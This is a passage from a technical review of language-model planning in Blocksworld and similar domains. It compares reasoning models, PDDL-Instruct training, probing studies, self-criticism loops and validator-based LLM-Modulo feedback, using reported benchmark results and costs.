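The recall hypothesis no longer seems to explain whole plans, since no remembered text could contain a plan of several hundred actions for a new arrangement of objects. A model could still recall a method, however. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and rebuilds, a method it could easily have learned from its training text. But the method does not specify which block is clear at each moment. The model has to work that out for each new problem, and GPT-4 made mistakes in this step even with five blocks.

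### What the intermediate reasoning changes

A reasoning model can write out a state, find that a precondition does not hold, and change the plan before it answers, whereas an impossible action written by an ordinary model is already part of its answer. Space for intermediate text is not enough by itself, since GPT-4 produced only eight more valid plans when given an example with every state written out. Reasoning models are also trained with rewards for intermediate text that leads to a correct answer, which could favour habits such as going back to check a step.

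It is harder to establish how closely this describes what the models do. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) credits o1-preview's better rule-following largely to self-evaluation, which it says made state tracking more accurate. The paper had to infer this because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. The visible answers are consistent with this explanation. For one Mystery Blocksworld problem, o1-preview listed each action's preconditions, noted which earlier step had satisfied each one, and wrote down the facts the action added and deleted. A validator tracks the same information. However, the model may have written this list to explain a plan it had found some other way.

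Controlled comparisons give better evidence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the ACPBench-Hard questions to small open-weight models, with and without long reasoning. Reasoning made them better at deciding which actions are possible, predicting the next state and checking a plan. It did little for questions about whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. Larger models likewise outperformed smaller ones mainly on the first group of questions. In these models, then, reasoning mainly improved the step-by-step tracking that a symbolic world model performs. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for systems like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

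Kharlapenko and colleagues measured QwQ-32B's internal activity each time it wrote the name of an action while reasoning about disguised problems. At first, the patterns for a given action differed from one disguise to another. They grew more alike over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, perhaps because the model was learning what the action does regardless of its name. When the researchers inserted these later patterns early in the reasoning, accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points for some sets of names, but by much less on average. Inserting random patterns in the model's early layers also helped a little, possibly because they disrupted the names' misleading meanings.

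The version of the model without reasoning training developed similar patterns when it processed the same text. So it already had the ability to adapt to new names, and the reasoning model contributed the long text that made use of that ability.

This doesn't mean a reader can take the intermediate text at face value. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a valid trace, whose steps are sound, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model relied on. A trace can have either property without the other. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the step-by-step records of a search algorithm as their reasoning. One model learned from the correct records and solved 80% of new mazes of the same type. Another learned from the records of different mazes, so its reasoning was unrelated to the problem,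 and it solved 83%. A model trained on solutions alone solved 10%.

The intermediate text helped greatly, but its meaning contributed nothing. These were tiny models with a single task, and it would be surprising if a frontier model could write a valid 1,000-action plan after irrelevant reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that a sensible trace is not enough evidence that the reasoning in it produced the plan.

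### How short the plans are

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether Gemini 3 Pro also finds the shortest ones. They built Blocksworld problems in which a formula gives the answer. In the main kind, each block that the goal mentions stands in a different tower, and the lowest block of the goal tower can stay where it is. If *k* blocks have to form the goal tower and block *b* has depth(*b*) others on top of it, the shortest plan has

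2 × (sum of all depth(*b*)) + 2(*k* − 1)

actions. Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each goal block except the lowest takes two to put in place. In their simplest example of 50 blocks, the goal is to have b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, which gives 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

The problems come in four series that grow steadily harder:

| Series | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
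|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers, more towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| More towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Taller towers, with a single target block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| More towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Pro as following the optimal plan length with near-perfect precision. That is fair for the first and third series if only valid plans are counted. Across all four series, the model solved 61 of 174 problems, and 43 of those plans used the fewest possible actions.

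The optimal plans are also easier to find than they seem. When each tower contains one goal block, clearing the goal blocks and then stacking them in order always gives a shortest plan. When a tower contains two, some blocks should go straight to their final place instead of being put on the table first. Gemini 3 Pro usually didn't do this, and most of its longer plans exceeded the minimum by 20% to 35%. It seems to have applied a good fixed method, and there is little sign that it searched for the shortest plan.

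The comparison with classical planners is also lopsided. LAMA and a planner that guarantees shortest plans had 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the Corrêa study, and neither is specialised for the blocks world. LAMA solved only the easiest problems in each series, and the other planner solved almost none. A short program that clears and stacks blocks in the order described would solve every problem in the first three series optimally.

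Gemini 3 Pro did nearly as well on a disguised version of the first three series, which describes the tasks as editing an abstract graph and never mentions blocks. It solved 41 of these 124 problems, compared with 43 in their original form.

When the model's plan succeeded, its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per action. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulates the plan one step at a time. The summaries of its reasoning fit that account, since they list the blocks above each target and then go through them in order. But drafting a list of actions once or twice, without tracking any states, would also take a constant number of tokens per action. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model is repeating a pattern.

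### Cost and undetected failures

The planners in the Corrêa study ran on a single processor core and typically needed only seconds for the tasks they solved. The models need clusters of specialised chips, and DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues give no price per task but say the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Disguising the tasks with random names increased the computation further for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote much longer reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

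Small problems no longer require the most expensive models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench domains, including Mystery Blocksworld. Adding a PDDL-based planning system changed its average by only 0.1 points. The same system helped GPT-5.4 considerably, bringing its score to 100% in three of the domains, so even recent models differ in how much they benefit from such a system.

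Using the model once per domain instead of once per task also limits the cost. In *LeanPlan* (October 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, and a machine-checked proof that the estimate is never too high. A conventional search program then uses the heuristic to find shortest plans. With this heuristic, the program solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the leading planner that finds shortest plans. The model does no planning itself, and the proof and the search together guarantee that the plans are the shortest possible.

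Unaided models offer no such guarantee. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved, and Scorpion Maidu left 126. A planner that runs out of time returns nothing, so the user knows it failed, but a model can return a complete plan that does not work. In the series where Bohnet and colleagues increased everything at once, Gemini 3 Pro failed 17 problems, and in five of them its invalid plan had exactly as many actions as the shortest valid one. The longest of these five plans had 1,284 actions. A user could not tell from its length that it was wrong, and few people would check that many steps by hand, but a validator can find the error by running the plan once.

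## Teaching a model the transition rules in training

A validator can show that a finished plan is wrong, but it does not improve the model that wrote it. Several research groups have therefore used validators during training, so that a model learns to apply the rules itself and can plan without a symbolic world model. The main example is PDDL-Instruct, which Verma and colleagues published in 2025. They used this method to train two non-reasoning models, GPT-4 and Meta's small open-weight Llama-3-8B.

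### How PDDL-Instruct works

In the first phase, each training text contains a domain, a problem, a plan and an explanation. Some plans are correct, and the explanation shows that each action's preconditions hold. Others contain a deliberate mistake, such as an impossible action, a wrong effect or a final state that doesn't satisfy the goal, and the explanation identifies the mistake.

At least one of the published explanations is wrong. Three blocks are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The faulty plan begins by stacking A on B. The explanation is right that the arm isn't holding A, but its corrected plan is to pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B and stack it on C. VAL would reject this plan at the third action, because B can't be picked up with A on top of it. If the training set contains more explanations like this one, the model was learning some false rules along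 with the true ones.

In the second phase, the model writes plans as a chain of states and actions. In one training example, C is on B, and B and A are on the table. The goal is to have A on C and C on B. Translated from PDDL, the model answer is:

| | Step 1: pick up A | Step 2: stack A on C |
|---|---|---|
| State before | C on B, B on table, A on table, C clear, A clear, hand empty | C on B, B on table, C clear, arm holding A |
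| Precondition check | A clear: true; A on table: true; hand empty: true | Arm holding A: true; C clear: true |
| Add effects | Arm holding A | A on C, hand empty, A clear |
| Delete effects | A on table, hand empty, A clear | Arm holding A, C clear |
| State afterwards | C on B, B on table, C clear, arm holding A | A on C, C on B, B on table, hand empty, A clear |

VAL checks every transition in the model's chains, and the results become training data for the next round. There are 10 or 15 rounds, each with two stages. The first trains the model on single transitions. Its main penalty is the number of facts that differ between the state *s* that the model wrote and the correct state *s*′:

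*d*(*s*, *s*′) = |*s* \ *s*′| + |*s*′ \ *s*|

The first term counts extra facts, and the second counts missing ones. If the model's state after step 1 still listed A as on the table, the distance would be 1. A precondition violation adds only 0.1 to the penalty. The second stage trains the model on whole plans, penalizes invalid ones, and also trains it to predict VAL's result.

The formulas specify what to penalise but not how the penalty should change the model's weights. Ordinary gradient-based training requires a penalty that varies smoothly with the weights, which a count of wrong facts in a finished text does not, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to work out this step themselves.

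During testing, the model still writes out its states, but it receives no feedback. VAL only scores the final plan.

### Binary and detailed feedback

Verma and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback during training. They describe binary feedback as only a verdict on each action, valid or invalid, and detailed feedback as a verdict with the reason. Their published prompts differ less than these descriptions suggest. In one example, the model planned to pick up B, stack it on C and stack A on B, without picking up A. The "binary" prompt lists every fact that the first two actions added or deleted and identifies the third action as the one with an unsatisfied precondition. The "detailed" prompt adds that the arm must be holding A and explains each step. The experiment therefore compares two fairly informative kinds of feedback, and its results provide little evidence about how well a plain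 "invalid" would work.

The table gives the percentage of valid plans on 100 test problems per domain. In the Logistics domain, trucks and airplanes deliver packages. The last three columns show results with 15 rounds of the second phase.

| Model and domain | Untrained | First phase only | Second phase only, detailed | Both phases, binary | Both phases, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Blocksworld | 28% | 78% | 72% | 89% | 94% |
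| Llama-3-8B, Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 32% | 17% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B, Logistics | 11% | 23% | 45% | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35% | 41% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 17% | 19% | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 6% | 27% | 51% | 69% | 78% |

The gains are large, although o1-preview had already reached 98% on PlanBench's own Blocksworld problems a year earlier without this training.

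Detailed feedback beat binary feedback in every comparison, by 5 to 15 points. Ten rounds of it even did better than 15 rounds of binary feedback, so naming the missing fact seems to help more than five extra rounds of training. In Verma and colleagues' own results, going from 10 to 15 rounds added an average of 5.5 points with binary feedback and 4.5 with detailed feedback. This contradicts their conclusion that models make better use of extra rounds when the feedback is detailed.

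Many failures still came from misapplying the rules. For Llama-3-8B with detailed feedback, violated preconditions and wrong effects together made up about 58% of failures in each domain. In Mystery Blocksworld, wrong effects were the largest category, even though training penalised them directly.

It is also unclear how much the correct states in the chains contributed, because Verma and colleagues did not train a comparison model on chains taken from other problems. In the maze experiment described in the previous section, Valmeekam and colleagues found that irrelevant reasoning helped small models as much as correct reasoning did. Even models trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct answer, and further training with rewards for correct answers did not reliably make the steps more valid. The advantage of detailed feedback in Verma and colleagues'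 experiment is some evidence that content matters, since both versions of the model wrote chains of the same form.

An earlier study, *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024), found a smaller benefit from stating the rules. It trained a model on plans with each action's preconditions and effects written beside it. More of the model's plans became executable, but this did not directly raise the share that were valid. The study's most effective method was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. A valid plan scored 1, and an invalid plan scored a fraction based on its longest unbroken match with a reference plan, so matching three consecutive actions of a seven-action reference scored 3/7. On longer problems, reinforcement learning raised validity by 7% and executability by 9%.

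### What fine-tuned planners represent internally

A model could write valid plans by imitating familiar sequences, without any internal record of which actions are possible. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (June 2026), Emami, Qiang and Graf looked for such a record in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on a simplified version of Logistics.

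They trained separate versions on efficient plans from Fast Downward, on random walks, and on random walks that never return to an earlier state. In a random walk, a program chooses possible actions at random for a few steps and then treats the final state as the goal. When the models wrote only actions, 97% to 100% of their plans for new problems of the same size reached the goal.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. If it succeeds, the activity contains that fact in an easily accessible form. Emami and colleagues trained one set of probes to distinguish possible next actions from impossible ones. They scored the probes with F1, which is 1 when a probe finds every possible action and labels no impossible action as possible. From the middle layers of the network upwards, the probes scored close to 1 for all three kinds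 of training data, even though the fine-tuning data contained no impossible actions.

Probes for individual facts detected "the hand is empty" perfectly but did poorly on "this block is on that one". The model must have some information about what is on what, since unstacking C from A is possible only if C is on A. It may store that information in a form a linear probe can't read, or represent it only for the blocks in the action it is processing. Any particular pair of blocks is also rarely stacked, so the probes may have had too few positive examples to learn from.

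The models' output probabilities were often a much worse guide to which actions are possible. The table gives the share of test plans in which, at a randomly chosen step, the model rated every possible next action as more probable than every impossible one:

| Training data | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without returns | 36% | 33% |
| Fast Downward's plans | 9% | 4% |

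The version trained on Fast Downward's plans solved almost every problem of the size it had trained on but nearly always failed this test. It had learned which action a good planner takes next, and it gave almost no probability to any other action, whether it was impossible or merely pointless. A user therefore can't tell from those probabilities whether an action is possible. The model may still have some information about the rules despite its low score.

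Random walks probably did so much better because they contain many actions that are possible but pointless. Practice on many different states may help in the same way. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model practised finding paths between all pairs of the 73 arrangements of four blocks. Reinforcement learning improved its knowledge of which arrangements are one move apart, and one variant, Q-learning, made that knowledge nearly complete. The practice covered every arrangement, so this result does not show what happens with new ones.

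Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information that the probes detected. A probe can detect information that does not affect which action the model chooses next.

### Training a model to abandon a failed search

Training data usually contains only finished plans, so it has no examples of an attempt going wrong and restarting from an earlier point. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Pyligent, a method that adds such examples. The model first learns from correct plans. It then explores its own continuations, and a validator labels the ones that break a rule. Each failed branch becomes an example in which the right response is a "backtrack" command naming the step to return to. The exploration starts near the end of a known solution, where few steps remain, and gradually moves back to the beginning.

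When the trained model issues this command during a test, a program removes the abandoned steps from the text, and the model continues from there. The plan is still a draft and the arm has not carried out those steps, so this would work even for actions that the arm could not undo.

For Blocksworld, Beresnev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 3,035 problems with solutions of up to 16 actions and tested it on 2,740 problems with solutions of up to 42. The base model solved none of the test problems. After training on correct plans alone it solved 29.4%, and with Pyligent it solved 50.4%. The difference between the two is 21 points, although the paper's abstract gives the gain as 13.

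Success fell as solutions grew longer, but Pyligent outperformed training on correct plans across the observed range. It also backtracked more often on problems with longer solutions. About half of its successes on problems with 28-action solutions involved a backtrack, but it solved few problems of that length.

Backtracking explains only a small part of the gain. Pyligent alone solved 25.2% of the problems, and a little over a tenth of those successes involved a backtrack. In most of the others, the model wrote a better plan from the start, perhaps because exploration had given it more varied examples. Only 14.4% of its backtracks returned to the last correct step before the mistake.

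The method helped much more on a task designed to require backtracking. In a hidden maze-like graph, the model sees only the exits from its current position, and a dead end may not become apparent until several moves after the wrong turn. Checking preconditions can't prevent these mistakes, because every move into the dead end is possible. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 3.8% of these problems after training on correct paths and 76.5% with Pyligent.

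### More blocks and new domains

PDDL-Instruct's results do not show how well its training transfers. Verma and colleagues do not break the results down by plan length or number of objects. They describe the test domains as unseen but do not list the training domains, and all their published training examples come from Blocksworld.

Emami and colleagues provide a clearer test. They gave their models, trained on three to five blocks, PlanBench problems with six to ten. In each cell, the first figure is the share of plans that were executable and the second is the share that reached the goal:

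| Blocks | Fast Downward's plans | Random walks without returns | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% / 59% | 53% / 53% | 72% / 0% |
| 7 | 40% / 31% | 30% / 28% | 60% / 0% |
| 8 | 23% / 14% | 14% / 6% | 55% / 0% |
| 9 | 16% / 6% | 16% / 2% | 51% / 0% |
| 10 | 10% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 58% / 0% |

The version trained on ordinary random walks wrote the most executable plans but never reached a goal. Short random walks prepare a model poorly for problems that require a long, directed plan. Emami and colleagues emphasise that random walks without returns transfer better than ordinary ones, but the version trained on Fast Downward's plans did at least as well as the one trained on walks without returns. The difference between these two is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs.

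The probes for possible actions still worked well with six to ten blocks, so the models kept much of their information about the rules even as their plans failed.

Writing out every state, as PDDL-Instruct does, is also harder for large problems because adding blocks lengthens both the plan and the description of each state. Emami and colleagues also trained versions that wrote the full state after each action, but left them out of this test because their answers would have been about 2.5 times as long as those in training. Even on problems of the original size, some of these versions needed extra training data to perform well.

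*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, January 2026) reports even worse transfer to new domains. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 examples from ten competition domains. The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none of 500 problems in two unseen domains.

They then used VAL's validation result as a reward. A valid plan earned 1 point, an executable plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan with an impossible action lost 0.1. This version scored 78.1% in the familiar domains and again 0% in the new ones. Impossible actions were relatively rare in the new domains. Most plans there looped or wandered without approaching the goal, as did most plans from the model trained without the reward.

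In the same study, Belcamino and colleagues found that a small model's skill can depend heavily on the format of its training data. When they removed the step numbers and brackets from the training plans, the Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 4%. Training with VAL's reward raised it to 92% in the new format, so the validator could fix a weakness in a familiar domain even though it did not help with new ones.

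On unfamiliar problems, the models in both studies were better at following the rules than at pursuing the goals. Rejecting impossible actions one at a time would therefore do little to help a model whose actions are valid but don't lead toward the goal. All of these models have at most nine billion parameters, and larger models with broader training may do better on unfamiliar problems.

### Whether training can replace the checker

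A trained model would not need VAL if it could reliably check its own plans. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to check plans longer than those in its training data. They proved that it can, under an idealised model of training, in domains where every effect of an action changes something. The four blocks-world actions meet this condition.

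In such a domain, the network can check a fact just by counting. It starts with 1 if the fact is initially true and 0 otherwise, then adds 1 for each action that makes the fact true and subtracts 1 for each action that makes it false. In the report's first example, C starts on A, so the count for "A is clear" is 0. Unstacking C from A would raise it to 1. The faulty plan never unstacks C, so the count is still 0 when the plan reaches the step of picking up A.

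Counting fails when an action can have an effect that is already true. Suppose a plan puts red in a bag twice, then removes all the red. Subtracting removals from additions gives 1, but the bag contains no red. A checker has to find the last action that affected the colour. Sarrof and colleagues proved that in some such domains, transformers should not be expected to learn a method that extends to longer plans.

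Experiments with small transformers fit the theory. The networks trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and judged plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high when every effect changed the state, but fell with plan length when effects could leave it unchanged. In a puzzle where the effect of pressing a light depends on which lights are already on, the networks did no better than chance. Rewriting the puzzle with a separate action for each case raised their accuracy to nearly perfect. Whether a model can learn to check plans therefore depends partly on how the domain is written.

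Even where learning works, its practical value is limited. PDDL-Instruct needs a PDDL description of the domain to train the model, and anyone who has that description can also run VAL on every finished plan with little computation. Without that check, a model that is right 94% of the time still returns 6 faulty plans in every 100, with no reliable way to tell which. Training would be most useful in domains that have no formal model, but success there depends on transfer to new domains, where the evidence is weakest. Verma and colleagues suggest using a trained model with an external checker, since better first drafts should need fewer corrections.

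## Self-criticism compared with a validator's feedback

Having a model check its own plan and fix any mistakes takes less compute than training it further. The idea is appealing because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested it with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. Newer models judge plans much better, so GPT-4's scores are out of date. The experiment is still useful because it separates the effects of the judge, the feedback and the extra attempts, which most revision loops mix together.

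### How GPT-4 judged and revised a plan

GPT-4 wrote a plan for a problem described in English. In response to a separate prompt, it then judged whether the plan was valid and, if not, what was wrong with it. If GPT-4 accepted the plan, the process ended and returned that plan. Otherwise GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

In one example, orange was on yellow, yellow was on red, and red and blue were on the table. The goal was a single tower of orange, red, blue and yellow, from the bottom up.

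| Round | GPT-4's plan | GPT-4's judgement | What VAL would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put orange on the table, yellow on orange, blue on red and yellow on blue, then pick up red | Invalid: yellow can't be moved at step 7 because blue is on it | Fails at step 9: red not clear |
| 2 | Put orange and yellow on the table and blue on red, then stack orange on red | Invalid: red is not clear because blue is on it | Fails at step 8: red not clear |
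| 3 | Put orange and yellow on the table, then stack blue on red, orange on blue and yellow on orange | Valid | Red not on orange, yellow not on blue |

In round 1, GPT-4 correctly judged the plan invalid, but the reason it gave was false because blue was on red at that point. Its second criticism was correct. The next plan had no impossible actions but built the wrong tower, and GPT-4 accepted it.

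### The conditions and their results

Stechly and colleagues also ran the loop with VAL checking the plans, and varied how much feedback GPT-4 received about its mistakes. In the resampling condition, GPT-4 received the original prompt every time, with no record of earlier attempts, until VAL accepted a plan or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of valid plans on 100 problems per domain.

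| Condition | Judge | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | None | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers | None | 42% | 4% |
| Self-criticism | GPT-4 | 55% | 0% |
| Told only that the plan is wrong | VAL | 60% | 10% |
| Told the first error | VAL | 87% | 8% |
| Told every error | VAL | 83% | 6% |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | VAL | 68% | 9% |
| Resampling, 25 attempts | VAL | 72% | 14% |

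The claim in the paper's summary that performance collapsed under self-criticism holds for Mystery Blocksworld and for a graph-colouring task, where the score fell from 16% to 2%. In ordinary Blocksworld, self-criticism raised the score by 15 points, although every version with VAL did better.

A separate test measured GPT-4's errors in judging 500 plans per domain. These included correct plans, plans with deliberate faults, random plans, and 100 plans that GPT-4 had generated.

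| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans rejected | 24 of 155 (15%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |
| Faulty plans accepted | 64 of 345 (19%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |

In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted only 3 of the 100 plans that the researchers had prepared as correct examples, and none of the three correct plans it had written itself. Its overall accuracy was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% that a judge would have scored by always answering "invalid". Self-criticism could lower the planning score to zero because GPT-4 usually rejected the correct plans it happened to write and replaced them with worse ones.

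In ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4's main problem was accepting faulty plans. It accepted 53 of its own 55 correct plans, but also 17 of its 45 faulty ones (38%). The overall false-acceptance rate was lower, at 19%, partly because GPT-4 rejected all 100 random plans in the test. The paper reports 64 false acceptances in total, but its breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49.

GPT-4 was worse at explaining what was wrong with a plan than at judging whether the plan was valid. Forty of its own plans contained an impossible action, and it did not correctly name both the action and the missing precondition for any of them. When it did reject one of these plans, the next attempt was therefore based on false information.

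### Extra attempts under a sound checker

VAL is sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid plan. It also accepts every valid plan, so the loop will return a correct plan if any attempt produces one. Extra attempts helped little without a way to identify a correct plan. Choosing the most common of 15 answers without a checker gave a correct plan 42% of the time, while 15 attempts with VAL gave one 68% of the time.

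The best result, 87%, was 47 points above a single attempt, and resampling alone accounts for 28 of those points. In Mystery Blocksworld, resampling did about as well as any kind of feedback. Resampling also uses less text per attempt, because each feedback prompt contains all earlier plans. The total amount of text grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds when feedback is used, but only in proportion to the number of attempts with resampling.

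If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of finding a valid plan is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With GPT-4's single-attempt scores as *p*, the formula predicts far more successes than resampling produced:

| | Predicted, 15 attempts | Observed | Predicted, 25 attempts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (*p* = 0.40) | over 99.9% | 68% | over 99.9% | 72% |
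| Mystery Blocksworld (*p* = 0.04) | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

The formula is wrong here because it assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose GPT-4 had a 60% chance on two-thirds of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average would still be 40%, but 15 attempts would solve almost exactly two-thirds of the problems, and further attempts would add almost nothing. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama 3 model solved math problems 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% after ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. The success rates measured for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. For a given average, differences in difficulty can only lower the result, so the formula gives an upper limit on what independent attempts can achieve.

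The formula also assumes a perfect checker. Iyengar derives what happens with an imperfect one. If the judge accepts correct plans with probability *t* and faulty ones with probability *f*, the success rate cannot exceed

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

however many attempts the model makes. GPT-4's error rates on its own Blocksworld plans, with *p* at 0.40, give a limit of 63%. The self-criticism loop scored 55%. The calculation again treats all problems as equally hard and ignores any effect of the criticism, so it's only a rough guide, but it shows why more rounds could not have brought self-criticism up to 87%.

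More attempts can even do harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied programs checked by unit tests, which sometimes pass faulty code. When accepting a faulty program was penalized, further attempts soon helped less and then did more harm than good. The models solved the easy tasks early, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong.

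### What the feedback added

In Blocksworld, the model solved 87% of problems when the feedback identified the first error, compared with 68% when it had the same number of attempts without feedback. A gap of 19 problems in 100 is unlikely to be due to chance. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, but that conclusion fits their other tasks better than it fits Blocksworld.

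Telling the model only that its plan was wrong helped no more than starting afresh, and listing every error helped no more than giving the first one. In a published example of the full list, picking up the red block fails at step 7 because the block is not clear. The next error listed is that the red block can't go on the orange block at step 8 because the orange block is not clear, but the list omits that the arm isn't holding the red block. The checker had apparently continued as if the impossible action had succeeded. Errors found this way come from a state the plan could not have reached, and fixing the first error may remove them or create others.

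### The LLM-Modulo proposal

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, turns this division of labour into a general design. The language model proposes plans and external critics examine them. "Hard" critics check correctness, which VAL can do for a PDDL problem. "Soft" critics assess style or a user's preferences, for example, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt, and the loop returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

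The guarantee of correctness comes entirely from the hard critics and covers only what their model of the world contains. A plan can therefore pass their checks and still fail for a reason the PDDL leaves out, as happens with the kitchen plans in SIMMER, a later case.

Someone therefore has to supply that model. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the actions, preconditions and effects, and a human expert correct them once per domain. For each problem, the user may also have to fill in missing details of the starting situation or the goal. They keep people out of the revision loop because checking every draft would take too much time, and because a person who knows the answer can steer the language model towards it without noticing.

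With VAL's feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. VAL had accepted every plan the loop returned, so the few Mystery plans were as trustworthy as the Blocksworld ones. For the other problems, the loop returned nothing. The design can't guarantee that the model will ever propose a valid plan, and if no plan exists, the loop runs until it reaches its limit. A classical planner with enough time and memory can search every reachable state of a finite problem and establish that it has no solution.

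Anyone with a PDDL model could run a classical planner instead, and Kambhampati and colleagues agree that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient when it can handle the problem. They argue that their design suits problems that don't fit a planner's language, such as planning a trip with a budget and loosely stated preferences, where separate programs can each check one requirement. On a travel-planning benchmark, ten rounds of these checks raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 0.7% to about six times that.

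The first half of the title "LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" has held up poorly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro now rivals the best planners without any checker. But the LLM-Modulo design doesn't depend on that claim, because a better model proposes valid plans more often.

### Validator feedback for newer models

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning models in an LLM-Modulo loop. The test set consisted of the 110 long Blocksworld problems on which o1-preview had scored 24%, and 55 problems from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle.

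| Problems and model | Alone | With a checker | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Blocksworld, o1-preview | 24% | 98% | 7 | $52 | $139 |
| Long Blocksworld, o1-mini | 1% | 10% | 4 | $16 | $41 |
| Sokoban, o1-preview | 13% | 44% | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| Sokoban, o1-mini | 11% | 13% | 4 | $5 | $17 |

The study has no resampling condition, but the formula for independent attempts gives a rough test of whether the feedback helped. With eight attempts, including the first, a model that succeeds 24% of the time could reach at most about 88%. The loop reached 98%, so o1-preview probably used the feedback in Blocksworld. In Sokoban, the same calculation gives a limit of about 66%, so extra attempts alone could explain the rise to 44%.

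A cheaper model with a checker can also beat a more expensive model without one. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini scored 94% for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller non-reasoning model, scored 97% for $2.48 after up to 50 rounds with a checker.

*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most recent test of this kind. Its loop combines VAL with a goal recogniser, a program that infers from a plan's actions which of several possible goals the plan is heading for. If the inferred goal differs from the real one, the next prompt includes the discrepancy. The table shows the share of valid plans after at most five rounds of revision.

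| Model | Blocksworld, alone | With feedback | Mystery Blocksworld, alone | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three, had almost no room to improve in Blocksworld but gained 22 points when the names were disguised. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to precise error messages, but they did not compare their loop with resampling, and five independent attempts could in principle have produced increases as large as DeepSeek-R1's. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because a second table in the paper lists Claude 3.5 at 94.7% with feedback in Blocksworld.

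Another of their experiments compared two stopping rules. When the loop stopped at the first valid plan, 71.3% of the final plans were valid and 50.7% were as short as possible. When it continued until it found a shortest plan, 54.7% were as short as possible, but only 63.2% were valid, because some revisions broke valid plans. A program could avoid this loss by keeping the best valid plan found so far.

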